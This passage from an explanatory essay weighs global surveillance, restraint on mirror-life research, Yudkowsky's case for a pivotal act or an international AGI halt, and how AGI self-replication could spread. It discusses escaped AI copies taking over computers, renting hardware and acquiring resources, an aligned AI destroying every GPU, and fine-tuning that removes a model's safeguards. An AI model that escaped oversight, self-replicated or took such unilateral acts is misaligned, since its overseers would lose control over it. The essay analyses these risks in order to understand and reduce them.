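The main danger, as Bostrom himself says, is that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew that their every word was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If it adopted a bad ideology, no other country would be left as an example of a different way to live.

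Tabarrok goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He points out that governments have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's standard of devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A government meant to guard the world forever would have to stay in power forever, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and block any invention that could create rivals. It would also want powerful weapons and an AI that watched everybody and could summon armed police, so it would develop dangerous technologies while stopping others from finding defenses.

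This argument depends on how the risks compare. Suppose civilization has a 10 per cent chance of devastation this century, and the Panopticon would reduce that chance to 2 per cent. If it also created an 8 per cent chance of an equally bad tyranny, nothing would be gained. The tyranny could easily be worse, because survivors might rebuild after the loss of 15 per cent of humanity, whereas a government that could detect every plot against it might never fall. Permanent tyranny would fit Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

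Bostrom proposes designing the system so that nobody can easily seize it. Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use it, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely by preventing a reckless one begun in panic. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay suggests that intense surveillance could be limited to certain activities and end once humanity gets through an unusually dangerous period. Under these proposals, surveillance need not lead to tyranny, provided its controllers respect the safeguards and give up their power on time. Bostrom quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that such a system would be hard to dismantle, even if officials had used it scrupulously at first.

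Ćirković raises a separate objection, that surveillance creates a vicious circle by radicalizing people and so enlarging the apocalyptic residual. How serious this is depends on how many plotters the system misses. If there are 8,200 people in the residual, catching 99 per cent of them leaves 82 at large. If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, the system would have to catch about 99.99 per cent to leave fewer than one. If resentment of the tags then tripled the residual, two or three would remain, and the system would have failed. Nobody has measured how many people surveillance would radicalize. Ćirković hopes that people radicalized by hatred of totalitarianism would be easier to win back, since their original objection was a moral one.

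### Whether liberty and faster progress would protect people better

Tabarrok would instead keep political liberty and let technology advance quickly in many fields. He argues that dangerous technologies usually have several possible antidotes. A cheap vaccine, good protective equipment or a stronger immune system could each defeat an engineered disease, without anyone watching laboratories. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing several balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time.

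The reasoning is valid, but the benefit is small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50 per cent chance of coming out before the black ball. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes out before the black ball or in the same handful is about 55 per cent. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, the chance that every antidote arrives in time is roughly one in 1,000 for single draws and one in 400 for handfuls of ten.

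Tabarrok also argues that faster progress shortens the wait for antidotes that come late, but an antidote protects no one until people have made and distributed it. In the comments on his essay, a critic points out that a destructive technology might need only one use in one place, while the protection might have to work everywhere all the time. Tabarrok answers that something should count as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger as soon as both exist. If infecting someone costs an attacker $5, for example, a vaccine might have to cost $1. This definition answers the objection but does not establish that such antidotes exist for every danger.

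Tabarrok's criticism of governments is stronger. Bostrom says that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike trivial to solve, since the authority could forbid it. Tabarrok replies that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Most states could tax pollution and stop subsidizing wasteful farming, but they subsidize both because small, organized groups benefit. He expects a world state to have the same failings on a larger scale. Still, he accepts that agreements and inspections have restrained nuclear weapons and that similar moderate measures could reduce other risks.

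Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks to the far future for new benefits of governance should look equally hard for new harms. He also worries that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites their response to fears about nanotechnology.

In 2018 Hanson also doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, because nobody had shown him data with such a trend. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. These findings are a useful check on claims that mass killing has been getting steadily cheaper,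 but they are weaker evidence about biology, where nobody has yet used the worst weapons. Hanson recommends improving the quality of governance, so that people can have more of it where they need it, with fewer drawbacks.

### Milder alternatives

For anyone who wants to reduce the danger now, Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures. Governments could track important equipment, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and protect whistleblowers. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it.

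He also proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything, because the order of invention still matters. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and its defense in twenty, and each year in between carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe during that gap is 60 per cent. If people delayed the danger by five years and brought the defense forward by three, the gap would shrink to two years and the chance would rise to 90 per cent.

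Bostrom acknowledges that the principle offers no lasting solution where attack is always easier than defense. It is also hard to apply in biology, where attack and defense often use the same tools. Tabarrok adds that restrictions constrain the wrong people. For example, a ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that want to fuel power stations, but North Korea would probably ignore it. He prefers to leave such choices to individual researchers and donors, whose mistakes other people can correct.

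Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made defense the center of a broader program called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and he favors those that people can use without a central authority. A world with better defenses would need less surveillance. According to Nielsen, Buterin stresses that the market should reward such work, but neither he nor Bostrom has worked out how to make it do so.

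Nielsen mentions a standard remedy, which is to tax technologies for the harm they impose on others, but the rate is hard to set. If a project had a one in a million chance of killing 1.2 billion people, the expected toll would be 1,200 deaths, and at $10 million per life the tax would be $12 billion. At one chance in a billion, it would be $12 million. Many projects could pay the smaller tax but few could afford the larger one, and nobody can estimate such remote risks well enough to know which to charge.

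Resilience means limiting the damage from attacks that nobody prevents. Stockpiles of food and protective equipment would help in many kinds of disaster, and Nielsen mentions proposals to harden whole cities against disease. Ćirković favors settling space, which would let people test risky technologies far from Earth, though he concedes that this won't happen soon. Resilience is most useful against attacks that are limited or slow to spread. It would do little for a city hit by a nuclear bomb, and nothing against an experiment that destroyed the planet.

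Nielsen does not want to live under Bostrom's Panopticon either, but he asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as those people have today, through mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that Apple seems to have done people little harm, even though it knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens. He also sees plenty of room for improvement, because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no competition.

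The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks because, unlike Apple, a system that had to stop every attack would need the power to arrest people and could not let anyone opt out. Nielsen has not offered a design and says much work remains. He sees his proposal partly as an alternative to building provably safe AI, which would protect people only if everyone who built powerful AI had good intentions. Other writers would have an aligned AI provide the protection.

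### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of one possible black ball, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA, for example, though chemists can make the left-handed kind. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. The cell might work just like an ordinary bacterium, but other living things would never have encountered one.

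Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that human antibodies would not work against mirror bacteria, and antibiotics might not either. Crops, livestock and wild animals could be just as defenseless, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognize them. A single release, whether or not anyone intended harm, might then be enough for the bacteria to spread through people and the environment and cause disease and crop failures on a catastrophic scale.

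Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China all later funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The warning that changed the field came in December 2024, when 38 scientists set out the risks in the journal *Science*. CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes their appeal to researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and to funders not to support the attempt, unless new evidence showed that the danger was small. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks.

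The restraint has held so far. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no known research group was trying to create a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts its creation perhaps ten to 30 years away. Chemists have made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but they can't yet make the complex structures that assemble a cell's other parts. No one has built even an ordinary cell from scratch.

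The moratorium is still voluntary, and scientists disagree about how far it should go. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some want to ban or heavily restrict the research. However, individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* rates the risks of such molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. This difference in risk supports Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva science diplomacy foundation. At a discussion covered in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), he argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework, while negotiations over the rules continued.

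A narrow restriction would preserve most of the medical benefits, but it would also allow work that makes a mirror cell easier to build. At the end of 2025, an international group of experts called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that research on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells could together lead to mirror life. Better detection might help if somebody broke the restriction. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that it may now be possible to detect such organisms, though detecting them would not stop them from spreading.

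Mirror life is an unusually easy case for restraint. Experts saw the danger decades before anyone could create a mirror bacterium, few laboratories have the necessary skills, and nobody is close to making money from one. Those conditions may not last. The UN's scientific advisers expect continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might try.

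## The argument that cheap AGI must be stopped by aligned AI

AGI is a harder case for voluntary restraint than mirror bacteria. Companies and governments around the world want it, and whoever builds it first expects enormous rewards. Yudkowsky concludes that restraint will fail and that an aligned AI will have to do what restraint cannot. His argument, which he sets out mainly in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, has seven steps:

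1. The cost of building AGI falls as chips improve and researchers publish better algorithms.
2. Ever weaker actors therefore become able to build it.
3. An unsafe AGI is easier to build than a safe one.
4. A single unsafe AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe.
5. If the strongest actors choose not to build AGI, they delay the catastrophe but do not prevent it.
6. Something must therefore stop everyone who could later build an unsafe AGI.
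7. Only an aligned AI could do that.

If all of this is true, whoever first has aligned AGI should use it for a pivotal act while few others have AGI, as long as the act does less harm than the catastrophe it prevents.

### How AGI could spread

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guesses that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world with AGI, five others will be able to do the same. He had described this spread in more detail in a September 2021 online chat with invited guests, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He expected Google's DeepMind to build AGI first and a second developer to follow about a year later, unless China, France or somebody else stole the code at once. If the second developer was Anthropic, it might also refrain from making its system as powerful as possible. But within two years the technology would start to reach less careful companies,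 hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that stole copies from one another. He thought that even if the first three groups held back, the fourth would go ahead.

So far, though, the most capable AI systems have become more expensive to build. In the 2000s Yudkowsky's institute hoped a small team with the right ideas might build AGI. Progress has since come largely from huge amounts of computing power, which only rich companies and governments can buy. If AGI always needs a vast data center, governments might control chips as they control enriched uranium, and hobbyists would never become a threat.

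Yudkowsky's argument can hold despite this objection. Record-breaking systems are expensive partly because developers keep aiming higher, but the cost of matching an existing system falls. Suppose the first AGI costs $10 billion to build, and that each year better chips cut the cost of matching it by a factor of 1.4 and better algorithms by a factor of 3. A group with $10 million could then match it after about five years. If only algorithms improved, the group would have to wait a little over six years, and if only chips improved, about 20. Stopping one kind of progress only slows the spread, which is why Yudkowsky says a halt would have to stop both.

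Theft could be even quicker. A trained AI system is a set of computer files, so a thief who copied them would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for chips to run the system. Yudkowsky worried that if all 150 employees of a company knew its secrets, some would reveal them over a beer. He also expected people of doubtful loyalty to copy the code once the danger became obvious.

Nobody knows how far the cost of building AGI could fall. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AGI doesn't seem to physically require a data center, but people may not find such an efficient design for a long time. If the cost levelled off at $1 billion, the number of possible builders might stay small enough for governments to watch them all.

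### Why careless builders might come first

A safe AGI has to be as capable as an unsafe one and also pursue the right goals, so it will usually take more work. Yudkowsky thinks the extra work is far beyond what people can do in time with present methods, though not impossible in principle. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, they would normally learn from their mistakes, but a serious mistake with a powerful enough system would kill everyone. They would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered, and before somebody less careful tried.

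Yet hardly anyone wants an AGI that ignores its makers. A guest in the 2021 discussion suggested that a careful group with an aligned AGI could satisfy its competitors by giving them the benefits they wanted. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their products do what customers ask. If one company solved alignment, it could publish the method, and even careless developers might copy it.

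Yudkowsky replied that many developers would go ahead anyway, because they found the project exciting or profitable and didn't expect it to destroy the world. This is a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Publishing a safe method would help only if developers used it, and more of them would use it if it were cheap and barely reduced performance. If there were thousands of developers, even a small expense or loss of performance would probably lead at least one to leave it out, though it might not if there were only five.

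Nielsen adds that safeguards are easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. This is good evidence that safeguards against misuse will not last once anybody can modify a model, but weaker evidence that an AI would acquire dangerous goals of its own.

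In 2020 Asya Bergal, a researcher on the risks of AI, described a scenario in which many people become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. The danger would depend heavily on the length of the gap. Suppose one group can build unsafe AGI in the first year, the number of such groups triples every year, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If somebody built safe AGI and used it to stop the others after two years, civilization would have a 96 per cent chance of surviving until then. If this took five years, the chance would be only 30 per cent, because 81 groups could build unsafe AGI in the fifth year alone.

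### Strategies for everyone, for a majority and for a few

The argument would fail if the good behavior of most developers could protect people from one bad AGI. Yudkowsky (2008) considered this possibility in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he classified strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a specific task.

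He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed but usually take decades, and they look more promising than they are because history books focus on the movements that had an effect. He thought local strategies were usually the most practical, since raising $100 million is difficult but much easier than changing global politics.

A majoritarian strategy for AI would aim to get most developers to build what Yudkowsky then called Friendly AI, roughly aligned AI. Researchers would learn from one another's successes, and laws could require them to report their safety methods or penalize them if their systems did damage. Some developers would still build unfriendly systems, but the friendly majority would contain them. He compared this to the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when rule-breakers could do harm but not cause a global catastrophe.

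Getting most people to follow the rules is not enough when a cheap technology can end the world. If a million people can build an unsafe AGI and 99.9 per cent of them comply, the other 1,000 can still destroy everyone. The remaining options are a unanimous strategy, in which nobody ever builds an unsafe AGI, and a local one, in which a single group builds an AGI that is both friendly and powerful enough to deal with any built later. Yudkowsky preferred the local strategy, although it meant solving a very hard technical problem on the first try.

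He also thought that no strategy could save civilization if one AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly AIs, and no AI could stop people from building more. Civilization would then survive only as long as everybody chose not to build such an AI. He considered this balance of abilities unlikely. Designing AIs to stay below some fixed level of ability would not help unless they could defeat more powerful AIs or prevent anyone from building them.

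A supporter of the majoritarian strategy can reply that thousands of aligned AGIs, backed by most of the world's computers, factories and armies, should easily defeat one built in a basement. Yudkowsky answered that people can't choose whether a single defector can cause a catastrophe, any more than they can choose the speed of light. He also thought that attackers have usually been ahead of defenders. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and nobody has a shield that can deflect a nuclear explosion. These examples are a good reason not to count on defense, but humanity survived both inventions. Whether an AGI could wipe out humanity, which no gun or bomb has done, depends on how far it could copy itself and act without human help.

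### What a delay is worth

If one unsafe AGI could destroy everyone, the developers closest to building it might agree to wait. Some people doubt that governments would allow this. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the risks of AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI from being created, because this would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. One conversation doesn't establish what governments would do, but people have reasoned the same way about nuclear weapons.

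Yudkowsky objected in the 2021 discussion that delaying AGI would achieve nothing. When a guest asked about making the public afraid of AGI research to make every project harder, he asked what three months or two years of delay would be for, "if we all die at the end". He also feared that officials would use the public's fear as a reason to build a government AGI first. Another guest pointed out that public opposition seemed to have slowed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the opposition had also driven the science abroad and blocked good uses of it.

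A delay is valuable if researchers use it to make progress on alignment. Suppose that learning to align AGI will take ten more years, and that careless groups will be able to build it in seven. A two-year delay would only postpone the catastrophe, but a four-year delay could prevent it. The objection that restraint only causes a delay is true, but it is strong only against people who propose a pause without a plan for using it.

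Yudkowsky did want to gain time in less public ways. He complained that AI researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, and that each publication shortens the time left before AGI. He wanted laboratories to let their staff keep discoveries secret without losing promotions. After the AI researcher Andrew Critch reminded him, he acknowledged that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, since people who think it impossible will not try. He expected some of the leading developers to cooperate, and was mainly pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them.

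### Why it would take an aligned AI

If something has to stop later builders, Yudkowsky thinks it must be an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. In response to people who propose using AI only for some harmless purpose, he points out that a sponge is also harmless, but building one would not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. If an AI too weak to be dangerous could stop every other developer, people could presumably do so already. He thinks they can't, because those developers are about as capable as they are.

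The AI would therefore have to do things that people could not work out for themselves, such as finding and destroying every GPU on Earth. A system that capable could also kill everyone, so it would be safe only if it was aligned. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which will melt down unless people actively maintain the features that keep it stable. The AI's makers couldn't rehearse the task, because everyone else would notice the first failed attempt to destroy the world's GPUs.

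An AI weak enough to be safe could still be useful. Machines can do simple work on a scale that people can't match. An AI that only compared satellite images with electricity records might find hidden data centers without being able to make plans of its own. People also leave many things undone that they are able to do, because they can't agree to do them.

Yudkowsky's reasoning fits companies better than governments, because a government, unlike a company, can close any competing laboratory on its territory without superhuman help. Governments may also have reason to cooperate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that all nations share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors, and that they can learn from how they handled earlier technologies with both useful and catastrophic applications. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that even a handful of major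 governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. That is a political judgment, and it could be wrong even if he is right about the technology.

A pivotal act also requires the developer to know that its AI is aligned. Suppose the leading developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its own AGI would destroy the world, and a 90 per cent chance that another developer's will if it does not act. Acting would then reduce the risk from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. But if governments could reduce the risk from other developers to 20 per cent, acting would be the more dangerous choice. The developer might also be wrong about its own system, and if several developers faced this decision, the first to act would probably be one that underestimated the danger of its own AI or overestimated the danger from everyone else's.

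### Where AGI fits among Bostrom's types

Bostrom mentions AGI only briefly in his classification of vulnerabilities. He counts a race to build superintelligence as Type-2a, like the safe first strike. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it was safe and letting a more reckless competitor take the lead. He cites a model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which adding competitors or making them more hostile to each other can increase the danger.

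Other AGI disasters would belong to other types. If the makers honestly misjudged their system and would have launched it even without competitors, the disaster would be a Type-0 accident. If AGI became cheap enough for a member of the apocalyptic residual to build a deadly one on purpose, it would be a Type-1 vulnerability, like easy nukes. The AGI proliferation argument is mostly about a danger that fits none of these types neatly, in which many weak developers can each destroy the world but none of them wants to.

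Bostrom comes closest to Yudkowsky's argument when he asks whether greater caution would prevent a Type-0 disaster. He answers that a careful first developer could help, but not if "an onrush of incautious actors" then got access to the same technology, unless the world had meanwhile become stable in some other way. In Yudkowsky's argument, the careful developer is the leading AI laboratory, the incautious actors are those who can build AGI later, and a pivotal act is one way to stabilize the world before they build it.

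In the example where the number of groups able to build unsafe AGI triples each year, the chance of surviving five years was 30 per cent. Making the first group perfectly safe would raise it only to 31 per cent, because that group accounts for five of the 121 yearly chances of disaster. To make a large difference, the first group would have to stop the others.

Bostrom does not claim that this would require an aligned AI. In a note to the same passage, he says that appeals for caution may not work on people who gain profit or prestige from a risk that everyone else shares, and suggests that the solution may require stronger global governance.

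### Nielsen's case against relying on aligned AI

In his 2025 essay on superintelligence, Nielsen argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could lead to catastrophe, because the basic danger is the power such machines would confer, whether people or the machines use it. An aligned superintelligence would greatly speed up science, and might soon discover recipes for ruin that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. He sees no way to get only the good results of understanding nature. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine, new materials and computers, but also to nuclear weapons.

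Developers could train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects that armies, many open-source groups and people who value truth above all else will want systems with fewer limits. He also thinks such systems will always be easier to build, because understanding nature is a clear goal, while people have to keep renegotiating what counts as safe.

Nielsen concludes that much alignment research may do more harm than good. It reduces some risks but also makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. No market pays for the institutions that would stop dangerous technologies from spreading. He thinks the best reply to his worries is that people have usually dealt with the problems of new technologies as they arose. He expects this to work well for AI in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up if superintelligence advances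 very quickly.

His objection is strongest against a future with many aligned AIs that each obey a different owner, since one owner might ask for a plague. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal, in which one aligned AI stops everyone else. That AI could refuse to pursue dangerous inventions, and it might recognize them early, as biologists did with mirror life. But it would also have to stop people from pursuing them without its help, for as long as anyone could. A single act against unaligned AGI would become permanent control over science, with much the same risk of tyranny as Bostrom's Panopticon.

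It is harder to judge whether alignment research does harm. If companies would build powerful AI almost as quickly without it, abandoning the research would give up some protection and gain little time. But if unreliable behavior is the main thing keeping AI out of important jobs, better alignment could speed up AI development considerably.

### From pivotal acts to an international halt

Yudkowsky argues that the first developer of aligned AGI should use it to perform a pivotal act, but he doesn't expect anyone to have aligned AGI in time. If he is right, a pivotal act is not a realistic option, and the only one left is the exception he allowed in *AGI Ruin*, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both chips and algorithms.

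Yudkowsky had dismissed this idea for years. In 2008 he wrote that giving up a dangerous technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy". In the 2021 discussion he said that he had written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in its computing industry, but that Earth was never going to do the same. *The problem of graceful deference*, an essay by someone who followed him into the field, suggests that his early preference for technical solutions led other researchers to invest too much in technical work.

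By March 2023 he had changed his mind about what to ask for, and in an article for *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI systems. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent such training. He had already thought in 2021 that governments could succeed only if they were willing to go that far.

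The main recommendation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, is also a halt. They want countries to move the most powerful chips to places where international inspectors can monitor them. They suggest barring anyone from keeping more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision, and they would outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI methods. In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted an agreement along these lines, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit training, ban dangerous research and track chips to check compliance. The "off switch" that MIRI asked for in 2026 is more modest, since governments would build the means to halt AI development without having to use them yet.

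Without the ban on research, the limit on chips would soon stop working. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 10,000 chips today, and that better algorithms cut the number to a third every year. After six years, 14 chips would be enough. Inspectors can find a data center with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but 14 chips could be hidden in a cupboard.

Under such a treaty, a few powerful countries could impose the halt on everyone else if they controlled the supply of chips and were ready to use force. The treaty would therefore not need the unanimous goodwill that Yudkowsky once called impossible. It would be closer to a majoritarian strategy, but only while AGI was still expensive enough for inspectors to find anyone building it. The argument for a pivotal act starts from the falling cost of AGI, but that falling cost also limits how long governments can wait before they agree to a halt.

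They would also need some way to end the halt safely. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that scientists could use the time to make people more intelligent, and so better able to solve alignment. Yudkowsky had considered this approach before 2008 but chose to work on AI instead, mainly because he didn't expect human enhancement to come in time to make much difference. A long halt would remove that difficulty. Nielsen objects that more intelligent people would also be better at discovering recipes for ruin.

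## How self-replication and autonomy set AGI apart from earlier weapons

The AGI proliferation argument assumes that one unsafe AGI could destroy the world, although no single bomb could. The usual explanation is that an AGI could make more of itself. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, based a broader warning on the same idea in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that older weapons lack, because their products can self-replicate. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot can become many.

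Joy also expected these technologies to be easier to obtain. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually took large programs. He thought that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, and that companies would develop them because they were profitable. His most extreme example was what nanotechnologists call "gray goo", a scenario imagined by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of the field, in which artificial bacteria outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days.

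Self-replication seemed far more dangerous to Joy in the physical world than on computer networks. He had worked on networks for much of his career, and he thought uncontrolled copying there could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. This distinction matters for AGI because its copies would be computer files. A million of them could do little harm unless they could affect the world outside their computers, for instance by shutting down power grids, operating factories or persuading people to work for them.

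### Four separate properties

People often describe dangerous AI as "self-replicating" and "autonomous" in the same breath, but a technology can have either property without the other. Four properties matter here:

- **Copying itself:** it produces working copies that can go on to produce more.
- **Acting without a human decision for each use:** nobody has to choose each target or moment.
- **Adapting to countermeasures:** it changes its methods when people block them.
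- **Acquiring resources:** it obtains what it needs to continue or grow, such as energy, money or computers.

A landmine explodes without anyone choosing the moment, but it never makes another landmine. A trading program can earn money without copying itself.

| | Copies itself | Acts without a human decision for each use | Adapts to countermeasures | Acquires resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | No | No, somebody decides to use it | No, engineers have to redesign it | No |
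| Pathogen | Yes, inside its hosts | Yes, once it is loose | Yes, by mutation and natural selection | Only from the hosts it infects |
| Traditional computer worm | Yes | Yes, once it is loose | Hardly, since its attacks are fixed in advance | Only computers with the flaws it exploits |
| AGI | Yes, if it can reach its own files and suitable hardware | Yes | Yes, by working out what went wrong | Potentially computers, money and human help |

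A pathogen adapts through chance mutations, which spread over many generations if they defeat a drug or vaccine. Joy mentions malaria parasites that became resistant to several drugs in this way. An AGI could instead read about a new defense and plan around it before encountering it.

Traditional computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, adapt less well than biological viruses. In 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's health service. But *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited had been available for months. Such worms stop spreading once enough people have fixed the few flaws they were built to exploit.

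An AGI could do everything in the table, because people can already do all of it with computers. The table doesn't cover whether an AGI would try. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for self-replication in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, where capability means whether an AI can succeed and propensity means whether it tries.

Making copies is also different from keeping them running. *SOCK* (2025), a test of self-replication in language models, grades the two on separate scales. The replication scale runs from copying a file to spreading across a network. The persistence scale runs from programs that end with the process that launched them to programs embedded in the hardware. An AI that made a thousand copies could score well for replication but badly for persistence if the copies all disappeared when the computers restarted.

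### One release and no attacker

Self-replication and autonomy change who could devastate civilization and how many people it would take. With "easy nukes", it would take hundreds of separate attackers, but a self-spreading pathogen might need to be released only once. If an AI can also choose harmful actions that nobody asked for, the person who releases it need not intend any harm.

Suppose a million people have a dangerous technology. Each year, each person has a one in 10 million chance of using it to attack and a one in 100,000 chance of losing control of it by mistake. On average, they will launch one attack every ten years and make ten mistakes every year. If the technology is a bomb that goes off only when somebody decides to use it, the world loses a city about once a decade. If it is a pathogen that only attackers release, and one release is enough to devastate civilization, the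 median time to devastation is about 7 years. If it is an AI that can devastate civilization after either an attack or a mistake, the median falls to 25 days.

In the last case, stopping every attacker would prevent only one release in a hundred. The example exaggerates the difference between AI and biology, because pathogens can also escape from laboratories by accident. It also assumes every release succeeds, though an escaped AI might run out of computers, fail to spread or do nothing very harmful.

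Self-replication and autonomy can also remove several barriers that make up the threshold. Copies of an AI could replace human helpers, who might go to the police. An AI that found its own computers would save its owner money, and if it also planned its own attacks, its owner wouldn't need to learn how. This goes further than the help chatbots give human attackers, since the person might contribute little more than the first instruction.

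### How far copies could spread

Suppose one copy of an AI escapes, and every copy makes another each hour. Suppose also that a million computers are powerful enough to run it and vulnerable to attack. There would be 1,024 copies after ten hours and about a million after 20, when the hardware would run out. In practice, growth would slow before then as unoccupied computers became harder to find.

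If an AGI started as one copy and the number of copies doubled every hour, it would fill 1,000 suitable computers in ten hours and a billion in 30, and growth would then stop. Multiplying the hardware by a thousand adds only ten hours of growth but allows a thousand times as many copies. If each doubling took a week instead, filling a million computers would take 20 weeks. People would have more time to respond, but there would still be a million copies at the end, because the available computing power sets the limit.

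An escaped AI could run more copies of itself by renting computers. Air and colleagues estimated that renting hardware for the smaller models they tested costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A million copies would cost $9 billion to $18 billion a year, which they would have to earn or steal. A more capable AI might need more hardware per copy. If each copy needed 1,000 chips, a million chips could run at most 1,000 copies, and scattered chips might not work together well enough to run even one.

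The doubling example leaves out the agents lost when owners find intruders, stolen passwords stop working or computing budgets run out. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) adapt a model from biology in which a population of AI agents grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts to spread succeed, each success adds two agents, and 20 per cent of agents disappear in the time an attempt takes. A group of 100 would gain ten agents and lose 20, so it would shrink. It would need a success rate above 10 per cent to grow.

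Cooperation could push the success rate past that point. If 10,000 agents shared discoveries and succeeded 15 per cent of the time, they would gain 3,000 members and lose 2,000. Agents that die out in a small group could therefore multiply in a large one. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect and see it in animals that survive better in groups. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on a few agents cannot establish that a large population is safe. This is already a practical concern. They note that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem.

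They call their model a toy theory, and it leaves out two limits on growth. It assumes that hardware never becomes scarce and that each agent's risk of removal stays the same as the population grows, although a large population might be much easier to notice. Nobody has measured whether a critical population size exists for real agents, or what it is.

### Tests of replication

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

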